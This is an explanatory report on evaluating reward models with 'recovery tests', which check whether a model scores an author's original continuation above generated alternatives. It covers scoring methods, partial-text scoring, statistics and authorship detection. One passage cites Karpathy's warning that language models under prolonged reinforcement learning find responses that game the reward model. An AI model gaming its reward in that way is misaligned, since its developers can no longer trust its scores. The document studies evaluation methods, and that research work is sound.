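# Testing reward models by whether they recognise the original continuation of a real text

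## What is a reward model, and why test it on text that already exists?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to represent how good the response is. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define it this way in *RATE* and add that reward models are usually imperfect proxies for what people prefer. For instance, a model trained to reward helpfulness may come to reward length.

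Developers use these scores to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to pick the best of several outputs. An error in the reward model affects whatever they train or select with it, so they need a way to check the scores. In mathematics and programming, they can compare the scores with correct answers, but there is rarely a correct answer for a short story or an essay.

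One proposed remedy uses existing writing. An experimenter cuts a text into pieces, has a language model write alternative continuations at each cut, and checks whether the reward model scores the author's continuation highest. No published paper appears to describe exactly this procedure, and it has no standard name, so this report calls it a "recovery test".

### How a reward model arrives at a score

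The older design is a language model with a scoring layer on top. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) showed human labelers an input with four possible responses and asked them to pick the best. Offering four meant labelers spent less time reading the input for each response they compared. The team then fitted a reward model to the choices. Because a reward model has to be able to process language, they built it by applying a randomly initialised linear function to the language model's final internal representation. Later designs keep the same plan. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes a "reward head" that takes the pooled internal states of a pretrained model and outputs a single real number.

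To get from choices to numbers, most such models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption about paired comparisons. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text about 73%, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices more probable under the formula, which raises the chosen text's score and lowers the rejected text's. When people pick from four responses, the probability of their choice is exp(r) for that response divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

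The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A line in a ghost story that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better written than a line in a tax guide that scores 1. The recovery test avoids this problem because all the candidates at a given cut continue the same text. It also closely resembles the four-way training task, with the author's continuation in place of the labeler's pick.

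A reward model's scores depend on whose choices it was trained on. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the output of a Bradley–Terry reward model as the probability that a text was close to a "preferred" text in the training comparisons. If those comparisons were between answers to chat questions, the score reflects preferences about chat answers, and we need to measure how far those preferences carry over to the middle of a novel.

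The other design needs no scoring layer. A developer gives an ordinary language model instructions for judging and reads a verdict from its output. Lambert reproduces a prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat systems, in which the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. The judge's instructions are to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes a prompt for grading on a scale of 1 to 10 and another for ranking several answers at once. Whole-number grades are coarse, so two decent continuations can easily both get an 8.

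A finer score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. The developer poses a yes/no question about the text and computes

score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. John David Pressman, an independent developer who publishes as JD-P, uses this method in *RetroInstruct*, a project for making training data. He writes a set of principles for the character he wants a model to have and turns each into a question, such as whether a response shows scholarship. Each principle has a weight and a desired answer. This method doesn't require collecting preferences first, and it can score almost any quality of prose that a person can phrase as a question, but the score depends on how the question is worded.

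### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the raw score. They used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where π is the model in training, ρ the model as it was before, and β sets the strength of the second term, a penalty for drifting away from ρ. Some restraint of this kind is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the text it learned from. Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, warned that developers cannot run this sort of training for long before the language model finds responses that game the reward model.

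In best-of-N, the developer samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which involves no training. At N = 16, the developer discards fifteen outputs based only on their scores.

Tree search applies the score to unfinished text. Its best-known form, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps: follow the most promising branch to its end, add continuations there, evaluate them, and pass the results back up to the branches they grew from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used it with a "value network", which estimated from a board position who would win. The forum post *Planning in LLMs* likens a language model's reward model to that network. AlphaGo's designers found that a value network trained only on data from complete games overfitted, so they generated 30 million distinct positions and had the program play each one out to the end. The post raises the possibility that reward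 models have the same problem, perhaps because they were trained only on complete conversations, and suggests letting completions branch at random points in a text. A recovery test makes its comparisons at such points, so it could show whether reward models do have this problem.

The comparison with Go is also limited because a finished story, unlike a finished game, has no winner. AlphaGo evaluated a position by combining its value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there, and a story played out to its last page provides no such result. *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which extends this kind of search to open-ended questions, notes that researchers had verified it mainly in fields with well-defined criteria, such as coding and mathematics.

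### Why prose has no answer key

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes two kinds of training that follow the first general phase. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used when a program can check the answer. Preference training is for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers can't write down a loss function for these qualities, so they collect human preferences as a substitute, at some cost.

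Pressman uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, to show why a checker matters. Even if a model writes a hundred invalid proofs for every valid one, Lean rejects the invalid ones, so they never enter the training set. Errors build up across rounds of training only when generation adds more of them than the check removes. Most questions about prose, he writes, are hard to put into a formal language, which makes them "fundamentally subjective and stochastic". Karpathy similarly argued that it is unclear what an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke would be.

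Pressman's partial answer is to use a rubric, which breaks a vague question ("Is this writing good?") into narrower ones that a language model can answer more reliably. A model that can't answer "Does this text demonstrate the feeling of rage?" may be able to answer "Does someone harm or destroy something in this scene?" and use that to work towards the harder question. But a language model still supplies the answers, so someone has to check that model too. He suggests starting with questions whose answers software can compute, such as the number of characters in a string or the grammatical facts that language-processing libraries like spaCy extract. These labels are certain, but producing them is very different from judging literary quality.

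Benchmarks of human preference are more relevant, but *reWordBench* (2025) reports that reward models' improvement on the standard ones may partly be overfitting. When the inputs were altered in ways that should not have changed the meaning or the ranking, the performance of leading reward models fell substantially. A supply of fresh test items would help with this.

Existing writing supplies test cases that nobody has to label, because wherever we cut a text, we know which continuation the author wrote. A single novel yields hundreds of these cases. But a reward model is supposed to measure quality, not authorship, so the recovery test also assumes that what a competent author wrote is usually better than what a language model produces at the same spot.

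### The test in one example

In an invented example, an experimenter cuts a story about a lighthouse keeper into chunks. One cut, or branch point, falls after these sentences: "For eleven days he had made the same entry: wind north, no ships. On the twelfth he sharpened the pencil first." The text up to that point is the prefix. The story continues, "Then he wrote: wind north, one ship, not moving." This is the original. A language model, the generator, receives the prefix and writes three alternatives. In the first the keeper feels a deep sense of unease, in the second he remembers his father, and in the third he writes the same entry again and goes to bed. The reward model scores all four continuations without labels showing which is the original. If the original gets 1.4 and the alternatives get 1.9, 0.6 and −0.2, the reward model has failed at this branch point because it scored the first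 alternative above the original. The experimenter repeats this at every branch point and reports the recovery rate, which is the share of branch points where the original scored highest. With three alternatives, random scores would give a recovery rate of 25%.

Researchers have also used real continuations to train models to write, whereas the recovery test uses them to evaluate reward models. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), a model is rewarded for writing a plan that makes the actual next chapter of a book easier to predict.

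### Backtranslation

Machine translation researchers have already used the idea of starting from an output known to be good. Translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, which is scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) took sentences in the target language, had a machine translate them back into the source language, and added the resulting pairs to the training data. An English-to-German system, for example, would train on genuine German sentences paired with machine-made English ones. The English may be clumsy, but the system learns to produce the genuine German. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human reference translations, rose by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German and by 2.1 to 3.4 points from Turkish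 to English, a pair with little parallel text.

"Back-translation" can also mean a check in which translators turn a finished translation back into the original language and look for changes of meaning. Prilutskiy's *Back-translation check* describes an automated version in a commercial translation service.

The training method was also adopted to make instruction data, the pairs of requests and answers that teach a language model to follow instructions. Developers treat an existing document as the answer and have a model write a request that could have led to it. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier procedure of this kind to web documents, then had a model rewrite the documents as well. The rewritten answers suit their purpose but would be unsuitable for a recovery test because they are no longer the words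 that people wrote.

Pressman named RetroInstruct after backtranslation. In his smallest example, a model starts from the statement "The sky is blue" and generates the question "What color is the sky?" In a larger one, a model condenses a well-written essay into an outline and the outline into a prompt. In reverse order, the three texts show how to go from prompt to outline to essay, and a model can be trained on them. He gives several reasons why this works. One is that finding questions for known answers is often easier than producing the answers. Another is that language models can be better at a task than at its reverse. He found that Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, was better at splitting a word into its component concepts than at guessing the word from those concepts. Data generated in the easier direction can then be used to train a model in the harder one.

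Like backtranslation, the recovery test starts from a human text whose standing does not depend on any model's opinion. Backtranslation generates a new *input* for the known output, while the recovery test keeps the input and generates rival outputs. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* is closer to backtranslation, because its method works from a response back to the prompt. The recovery test also requires more of the human text, since each piece has to be better than the alternatives, whereas backtranslation only needs the text to be good. But even a good essay contains plenty of sentences that another writer, or a model, could have matched.

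RetroInstruct does not describe the recovery test, so it is not grounds for crediting Pressman with the test. His work is relevant because it includes related ideas and a system in which the test would have an obvious use.

### Choosing between branches: MiniHF and Weave

Some people write with language models by branching. Loom, an interface that the pseudonymous researcher Janus built for GPT-3, shows a text as a tree. The writer asks for several continuations, follows one, and can return to any earlier fork. Pressman's MiniHF has a similar web interface, where the user splits a session into several chains of completions and keeps the best. The user's choices become a feedback dataset that can be used to fine-tune both the generator and a separate evaluator.

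MiniHF also includes Weave, a search algorithm based on Monte Carlo tree search that automates choosing between continuations. The generator proposes continuations, the evaluator scores them with yes/no questions, and the search continues from the better ones, so the evaluator's scores almost entirely determine which text is kept. Pressman's weave-agent code (2024) uses Weave to write the next step of a computer program. Judging by the names of its default settings, the search generates up to 72 continuations of 256 tokens each, in rounds of 24, looks at most three steps ahead, and keeps a single branch.

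One evaluator that the project released, *minihf_evaluator_mistral_7b_v0.1*, is a version of the open model Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 100,000 examples. Nine-tenths came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and the rest from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers that employees of the company Databricks wrote. The sample question in the evaluator's documentation is whether 2 + 2 = 4. This training is sensible for answering questions in general, but the documentation reports no test of whether the evaluator's "yes" answers to questions about a story reflect the story's quality.

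A recovery test would examine that directly, because the evaluator does the same job as in Weave. At each branch point, it scores several continuations of one prefix, and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The match is closest at the first step of a search. After that, Weave extends text that the generator wrote and the evaluator selected, so a small early misjudgement becomes part of the prefix for every later choice. In a recovery test, the prefix at every cut is the author's own text, even if the evaluator did badly at the previous cut.

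## How is the test run, step by step?

To run a recovery test, an experimenter needs a set of human texts, a generator, and the reward model under examination. The program is short:

```
for text in texts:
    chunks = cut(text, length=250)
    for i in choose(range(1, len(chunks)), 10):
        prefix       = join(chunks[:i])
        original     = chunks[i]
        alternatives = [generate(prefix, length=250) for _ in range(k)]
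        candidates   = tidy([original] + alternatives)
        scores       = [reward(prefix, c) for c in candidates]
        save(text, i, scores)
report(cluster_by=text)
```

Lengths are in tokens. The `tidy` function gives the candidates the same length and formatting. With 200 texts, 10 branch points per text and k = 3, the loop generates 6,000 alternatives (1.5 million tokens in total) and calls the reward model 8,000 times. Most of these lines involve a choice that affects the result.

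### Choosing and cutting the texts

The texts should resemble the writing the reward model will judge in use, and be good enough for the author's continuation to be a reasonable standard. To provide ten branch points, a text needs at least eleven 250-token chunks, or about 2,000 English words. Two hundred short stories are better than one long novel with the same number of branch points, because results from a single text tend to be similar.

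Chunk length determines how much evidence the reward model has. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of chat responses with a known winner, cut both to the same length, and measured the gap between their scores. The gap grew with length. One large reward model, UltraRM-13B, reached 63% of its maximum gap at 15 tokens, while a smaller one needed 35 tokens to do about as well. *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the recovery test. It branched machine translations from a shared prefix and used an automatic quality estimate to decide which branch was better. The best reward model agreed with that estimate for 66% of pairs that differed in the next token and for 86.3% of pairs of complete continuations. Chunks of a few tokens would therefore make almost any reward model look bad. The drawback of very long chunks is that a single score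 covers many separate decisions by the author. A few sentences is a sensible length, and an experimenter with a particular use in mind can copy its settings, such as Weave's 256 tokens.

The simplest way to cut is by counting tokens. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, joined web documents into one long stream, chopped it into sequences of fixed length, and split each sequence into a prefix and a continuation. Cuts of this kind often fall inside sentences, where the next word may be nearly forced. If the lighthouse story breaks off after "wind north, no", the alternatives will probably start with "ships" too. Cuts at sentence boundaries leave the generator freer, and they are more like the points where a writer stops to choose. (For training, as opposed to testing, Fan and colleagues got better results when they allowed cuts inside sentences.)

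In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead started a new segment wherever a language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, exceeded a threshold. Their segments are at most about twenty tokens long, which is too short for chunks, but an experimenter could use the same measurement to select sentence boundaries where the story could go several ways. The recovery rate would then describe unpredictable moments in a text and might not hold for ordinary ones.

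### Generating the alternatives

The generator can be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or a chat-tuned model, which has also learned to follow instructions. A base model continues the prefix directly. A chat-tuned model usually needs a request such as "Continue this story", and it may open with a remark to the user or resolve the scene too neatly. The right choice depends on how the reward model will be used. If it will choose between a particular generator's drafts, that generator should write the alternatives. A stronger generator makes the test harder, so a recovery rate means little unless the experimenter also reports the generator and its settings.

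One of those settings is temperature, which controls how often the generator departs from its most probable tokens. At a low temperature, the three alternatives may be nearly identical, so k = 3 adds little to k = 1. At a high temperature, they contain mistakes that a weak reward model can detect. Feng and colleagues sampled at 0.95. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model evaluations, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study and can shift the average score. The same reasoning applies here, so the best choice is the temperature at which the generator will be used.

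Drawing more alternatives is a better way to reduce noise. Suppose the experimenter draws twelve and the original outscores ten of them. The chance that it would outscore all three alternatives picked at random from the twelve is (10 × 9 × 8) / (12 × 11 × 10), or about 55%. The branch point then contributes 0.55 to the recovery rate, instead of the 0 or 1 it would contribute with a single draw of three.

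The candidates need the same length and formatting before they are scored, or the reward model may pick out the original by something other than its quality. For example, if the original ends with a full stop and the alternatives break off mid-sentence at the 250th token, the last character identifies the original. The experimenter can cut every candidate at the same token count, or trim each one back to its last complete sentence and discard sets whose lengths still differ by more than, say, 10%. The experimenter should also use one convention for quotation marks, dashes and paragraph breaks, and remove any page numbers that scanning has left in the middle of sentences.

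### Scoring the candidates

The reward model scores each candidate separately, with the same prefix. The experimenter can enter the prefix as the prompt and the candidate as the response, or can use a request such as "Write a short story" as the prompt and enter the prefix and candidate together as an unfinished response. The second format is probably better for a reward model trained on chat data, which contains many requests followed by answers but probably few prompts that consist of half a story. The choice may change the ranking, so it is best to make it before looking at any results.

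Reward models also have a maximum input length. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, trained theirs with a limit of 512 tokens, roughly a page and a half of a paperback. If the prefix and candidate exceed the limit, some software drops the end of the input without warning. The candidate is at the end, so all four inputs may become identical. The program should instead shorten the prefix from its beginning and give the generator the same shortened prefix. Otherwise, an alternative could depend on an event missing from the reward model's input.

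A long prefix doesn't guarantee that the reward model uses it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning problems, scores stayed much the same when the question was missing but changed significantly when steps of the solution were missing. The same may not hold for stories, but the experimenter can check by scoring the same candidates again with 2,000, 200 and 0 tokens of prefix, which requires no new text. If the recovery rate barely changes, the reward model is scoring the chunks as isolated passages.

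The test needs a rule for ties, which are especially common when judges give whole-number grades. Many programs pick the first of several equal scores, so an original that is always first in the list would win every tie. Splitting the credit is fairer, so that an original that shares the top score with one alternative counts as half a recovery. If a judge compares several candidates within one prompt, the program should also shuffle their order.

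### Why unfinished text is hard to score

At nearly every branch point, the candidates are fragments that stop after 250 tokens, whereas most reward models learned only from complete responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scoring layer of a standard reward model reads only the internal state at the last token. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that training uses only the output at that token, which is usually a marker for the end of the response. If the experimenter adds the marker after a chunk, the model scores the text as a story that ends in the middle of a scene. Without the marker, the score comes from a position where training never corrected the output.

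Rashid and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong. They treat the score of the first i tokens of a response y as a sum of contributions from each token:

r(y₁…yᵢ | x) = r(y₁ | x) + r(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + r(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Comparisons between complete responses constrain only the total score, and many different sets of token scores add up to the same total. A reward model could give every token zero except the last, which would get the whole score. It would rank complete responses correctly but be unable to tell any two partial responses apart. The paper's first theorem states that, in general, a reward model trained on complete responses may assign any score to a partial one.

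The theorem describes what training allows, but a real network might still score fragments sensibly because it processes them with the same weights as complete responses. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole, cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. Leaving out ties, the reward model's preference matched theirs 80% of the time on whole summaries and 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones. With about ten pairs at each length, these figures are only suggestive.

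Nikulkov's evidence is much stronger. He trained reward models from seven base models on a dataset of roughly 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth of it for testing. The standard reward models gave the preferred response the higher score 84% to 94% of the time when he read the score at the end of each response, but only 48% to 60% of the time when he read it halfway through, where chance is 50%. Xie and colleagues likewise found that reward models scored the opening of the eventual winner higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

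This is only partly due to flaws in the reward models, because the better response may not have the better opening. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare the same kind of fragments. At 5 tokens, they chose the opening of the better response less than 45% of the time. The first half of a response, however, can be much more informative. Nikulkov added two terms to the training objective that push the score at each token towards the final score, and his largest model's accuracy at the midpoint rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on full responses. The first halves must therefore have contained plenty of information that standard training had not taught the model to use. The gain depended on the base model, and for one of the smaller ones accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

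Studies of search methods disagree about how well a reward model's score for a partial response predicts its score for the finished one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found on 50 prompts that the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the text grew, and concludes that partial scores strongly predict final ones. *TreeBoN* (2024), which followed a different reward model sentence by sentence on 100 prompts, describes partial scores as chaotic and notes that a response with a low partial score could still finish very high. Some of the correlation in the first study is unsurprising, since a response that is three-quarters complete shares most of its text with the finished one. Both studies also compare a reward model's partial scores only with its own final scores. Nikulkov's comparison with known preferences is closer to what a recovery test requires, and it gives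 little reason to trust a standard reward model on fragments without checking it.

### Training on partial text

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on fragments directly. They cut both responses in a preference pair to their first i tokens and assume that the opening of the preferred response is preferred too. For each length i, training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

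Lᵢ = −E[ log σ( r(first i tokens of the winner | x) − r(first i tokens of the loser | x) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function and E is the average over the data. They admit that the assumption is loose, since people find it hard to compare unfinished texts, but they prove that it gives the scores a clear meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ of the difference between two fragments' scores equals the probability that a complete response starting with the first fragment beats one starting with the second.

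They tested the method by using the reward model to steer a language model token by token and having a separate reward model grade the finished texts. On Reddit summaries the average grade was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, an earlier method that steers with a reward model trained on complete responses. On dialogue the improvement, from −0.97 to −0.88, was not statistically significant. The reward model needed little extra training. A random sample of fragments 1.5 times the size of the original dataset achieved nearly the whole gain on summaries. A sample three times the size of the original dataset did slightly worse than one twice its size.

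Xie and colleagues also train on randomly truncated pairs, but they discard a pair if a reference reward model disagrees with the inherited label, and they give more weight to pairs on which the reference model is confident. They report improvements of 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's ratings of the resulting text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response were nearly as accurate on complete responses as those trained on the whole text. This suggests that much of what decides a preference between chat responses appears early.

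The test may be less reliable for fiction. A score trained in this way predicts how well a text will turn out, and Nikulkov notes that this prediction depends on who writes the rest and doesn't measure the fragment's own quality. If the keeper sharpens his pencil in chapter one because the pencil matters in chapter nine, a model trained on typical chat responses has no basis for predicting that. The author's chunk could then score lower than a livelier alternative, even though the author's book is better.

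Before running a recovery test, an experimenter can cut ordinary preference pairs to the planned chunk length and check whether the reward model still picks the winners. If its accuracy on those pairs is near 50%, its recovery rate will be hard to interpret. The experimenter can also place some branch points just before the last chunk of a story and instruct the generator to write an ending, so that each candidate completes the text. If the reward model recovers authors' endings much more often than their middles, it may have trouble judging fragments, although endings could also be easier to tell apart for other reasons.

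### From scores to a result

At each branch point, the original's rank is one plus the number of alternatives that score higher. Four measures summarize the ranks and scores:

- The recovery rate counts only first places, so chance is 1/(k + 1).
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of original–alternative pairs in which the original scores higher. Chance is 50%.
- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank. First place counts 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3, so near misses earn partial credit. With four candidates, chance is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52.
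- The score margin is the original's score minus the best alternative's. A negative margin means that the original lost.

In the lighthouse example, the original scored 1.4 and lost only to the first alternative, which scored 1.9. It therefore won two of its three pairs, with a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and a margin of −0.5. For a Bradley–Terry model, that margin corresponds to a prediction that 38% of people would prefer the original to that alternative.

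The recovery rate corresponds most closely to best-of-N, which keeps only the top candidate. It falls as k rises because the original has to outscore more alternatives, so rates from tests with different values of k aren't comparable. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on k in this way, so it is better for comparing results across tests.

Margins are harder to average. Yin and colleagues found that the mean and spread of segment scores change with position in a text, and fitted both as linear functions of the logarithm of relative position. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, the variance of scores between samples was nearly 46% lower in the second block of tokens than in the first, and over 75% lower by the fourth. All the candidates at a branch point have the same position, so the mean cancels out of a margin, but the spread does not. Dividing each margin by the typical spread at its position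 keeps a few branch points where scores vary widely from dominating the average.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter uses 200 texts with 10 branch points each and k = 3. The original ranks first at 1,100 of the 2,000 branch points, second at 450, third at 250 and last at 200.

| Measure | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 55% | 25% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 74% | 50% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.73 | 0.52 |

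The usual standard error for a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. But the formula assumes that the 2,000 results are independent, and ten branch points in one story share an author, a style and a plot. If the reward model scores the narrator's voice low, it may get most of the ten wrong.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions of this kind. The calculation adds a term for how far results within a group rise and fall together:

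SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Each s is a result (1 for a recovery, 0 for a failure), s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different branch points from the same text. When every text has m branch points and the average correlation within a text is ρ, this simplifies to

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is √1.9, or about 1.38. The standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 52% to 58%. The 2,000 branch points give about as much precision as 1,050 independent ones. In Miller's real examples, the adjusted standard error ranged from 1.1 to just over 3 times the naive one. The largest increase was on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

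The formula also implies that adding texts reduces the standard error more than adding branch points to each text. Doubling the branch points in each text to 20 would cut the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.3 points, while doubling the number of texts to 400 would cut it to 1.1 for the same number of scores. If the 200 texts come from only 20 authors, the experimenter should group the results by author.

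When two reward models score the same candidates, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between them on each text. Suppose a second reward model has a recovery rate of 59%. If we treat the two results as separate experiments, the 95% interval for the four-point difference is −0.2 to 8.2, so the second model may be no better. If the models tend to succeed on the same texts, and their recovery rates on each text have a correlation of 0.5, the interval calculated from the paired differences is 1.0 to 7.0, which excludes zero. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, computes clustered and paired standard errors from a table of item-level results.

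### One branch point or a whole path

A recovery rate of 55% can overstate how well a reward model would guide a search. To reproduce a ten-chunk path, the model has to choose the original ten times in a row. If the branch points were independent, the probability of this would be 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25% (one text in 400). On average, the model would choose the original chunk only 1.2 times before its first wrong choice. Random scores would recover a whole path about once in a million attempts.

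Correlation within texts makes complete paths more common, because successes cluster in the texts that suit the reward model. If the recovery rate varies between texts according to a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions that vary, a correlation of 0.1 raises the expected share of complete paths from 0.25% to about 2.2%, or about four texts in 200. The experimenter should therefore count complete paths directly instead of calculating them from the average recovery rate.

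Xie and colleagues prove that choosing the top-scoring piece at each step leads to the complete response with the highest final score if the reward model is score-consistent. A reward model is score-consistent if, whenever it scores one complete response at least as high as another, it also scores every opening of the first at least as high as the equally long opening of the second. Even then, the selection would recover the author's text only if the reward model scored that text highest. Score consistency is also a severe condition, because a better story's first page must score at least as high as a worse story's, even if the better story starts slowly. Xie and colleagues warn that enforcing it strictly could make a reward model worse at capturing meaning.

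## What would it prove if the reward model picked the original?

Developers would like to conclude from a recovery test that a reward model recognizes good prose. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The author's continuation is better than the alternatives.
2. The reward model gives the author's continuation the highest score.
3. Therefore, the reward model's scores track quality.

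An experimenter can observe the scores but has to assume that the author's continuation is better. Even if it always is, ranking it first wouldn't prove that the reward model rewards quality, because the original also differs from the alternatives in other ways. It may contain rarer words, British spelling, or a surname that the generator would never produce. A reward model that gives high scores to any of these could rank the original first every time.

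Watermarking is an extreme case. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" list at each step and makes the generator favor the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program that looks for green tokens can identify 99.8% of machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human news articles. If the generator in a recovery test had such a watermark, a scorer could do extremely well just by counting red tokens.

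A good reward model can also fail this test. In the lighthouse example, the reward model scored the alternative about the keeper's unease above the original. If most readers would agree with that ranking, the reward model was right, but the test still counts its choice as a failure.

Passing the test is evidence that a reward model's scores reflect quality only to the extent that a pass is less likely under other explanations. Suppose an experimenter starts with three equally likely explanations of the scores: they reflect quality, they reflect signs of machine authorship, or they are noise. If the chances of passing under these explanations are 60%, 90% and 0%, a pass raises the probability of the quality explanation only from 33% to 40%, and that of the authorship explanation from 33% to 60%.

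### The scorer that does best on the test

The authorship explanation deserves this much weight because the best possible scorer for a recovery test is an authorship detector. To see why, let p(y | x) be the probability that the author continues prefix x with y, and q(y | x) the probability that the generator does. Suppose we see two continuations, a and b, and know only that one is the original and the other an alternative. Either the author wrote a and the generator b, which has probability p(a | x) q(b | x), or the reverse, which has probability p(b | x) q(a | x). The chance that a is the original is then

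P(a is the original) = p(a | x) q(b | x) / [p(a | x) q(b | x) + p(b | x) q(a | x)]

A Bradley–Terry model calculates the same chance from the difference between two scores. Its answer is correct for every pair if the scores are

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prefix and so cancels out of every comparison. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that this score minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. They assume a finite set of possible responses, each of which either source could produce, and place no limit on the form of the scorer.

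When there are several alternatives, the candidate with the highest score is still the most likely to be the original, so choosing it gives the highest possible recovery rate. Research on detecting machine-written text uses the same score. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that the best possible detector compares a text's probability under the human and machine distributions.

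The formula has no term for quality. Its scores also depend on the generator, as a numerical example from Ma and colleagues shows, adapted here to the lighthouse story. Suppose the author describes the keeper's actions 80% of the time and his feelings 20% of the time, while the generator does the reverse. The best scorer then scores actions log 16, or 2.77 points, higher than feelings, which means that when a pair contains one of each, the action is the original 94% of the time. If the generator instead writes actions 35% of the time, the gap falls to 2.01 points.

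If a third generator writes actions 95% of the time, the gap becomes −1.56, so the best scorer scores feelings higher, even though the author seldom writes about them. The passages are the same in all three cases, so their quality can't explain the reversal.

### Discriminators and what they measure

Adversarial imitation learning uses this kind of score deliberately. A discriminator model learns to distinguish an expert's behavior from a learner's, and the learner then trains to get higher scores from it. For agents that choose actions, the corresponding reward in *OPIRL* (2021) is the log ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's.

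*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chat responses, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and smaller open models as students. Its discriminator is built like a standard reward model and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the student's. In effect, this trains a reward model to pass a recovery test that uses complete responses instead of chunks and a teacher model instead of a human author.

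*TAD* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes its discriminator reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The student model's reward is the log probability that a stronger model attributes the student's text to its own type of model. The researchers use correct answers only after training, to check whether the student has become better at the tasks.

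Similarity to the teacher can still be useful. Ma and colleagues used the same teacher as Chi and colleagues, and their student models improved by an average of 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points when rated by three judge models. The teacher was stronger than the students, so at least some of the features that distinguished its responses also made those responses better.

Authorship and quality coincide exactly under one condition:

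p(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) × exp(quality(x, y) / β)

This equation describes an author who writes like the generator but chooses better continuations more often, with β controlling how strongly quality affects the choice. Taking logarithms gives log p − log q = quality / β plus a constant, so the best authorship detector ranks continuations by quality. The training objective of Ziegler and colleagues would produce the same author distribution if the starting model were the generator and the reward were true quality. A recovery test would be an excellent measure of quality if human authors were related to the generator in this way. But human authors also have habits that make their writing neither better nor worse, and a detector can use those to identify them.

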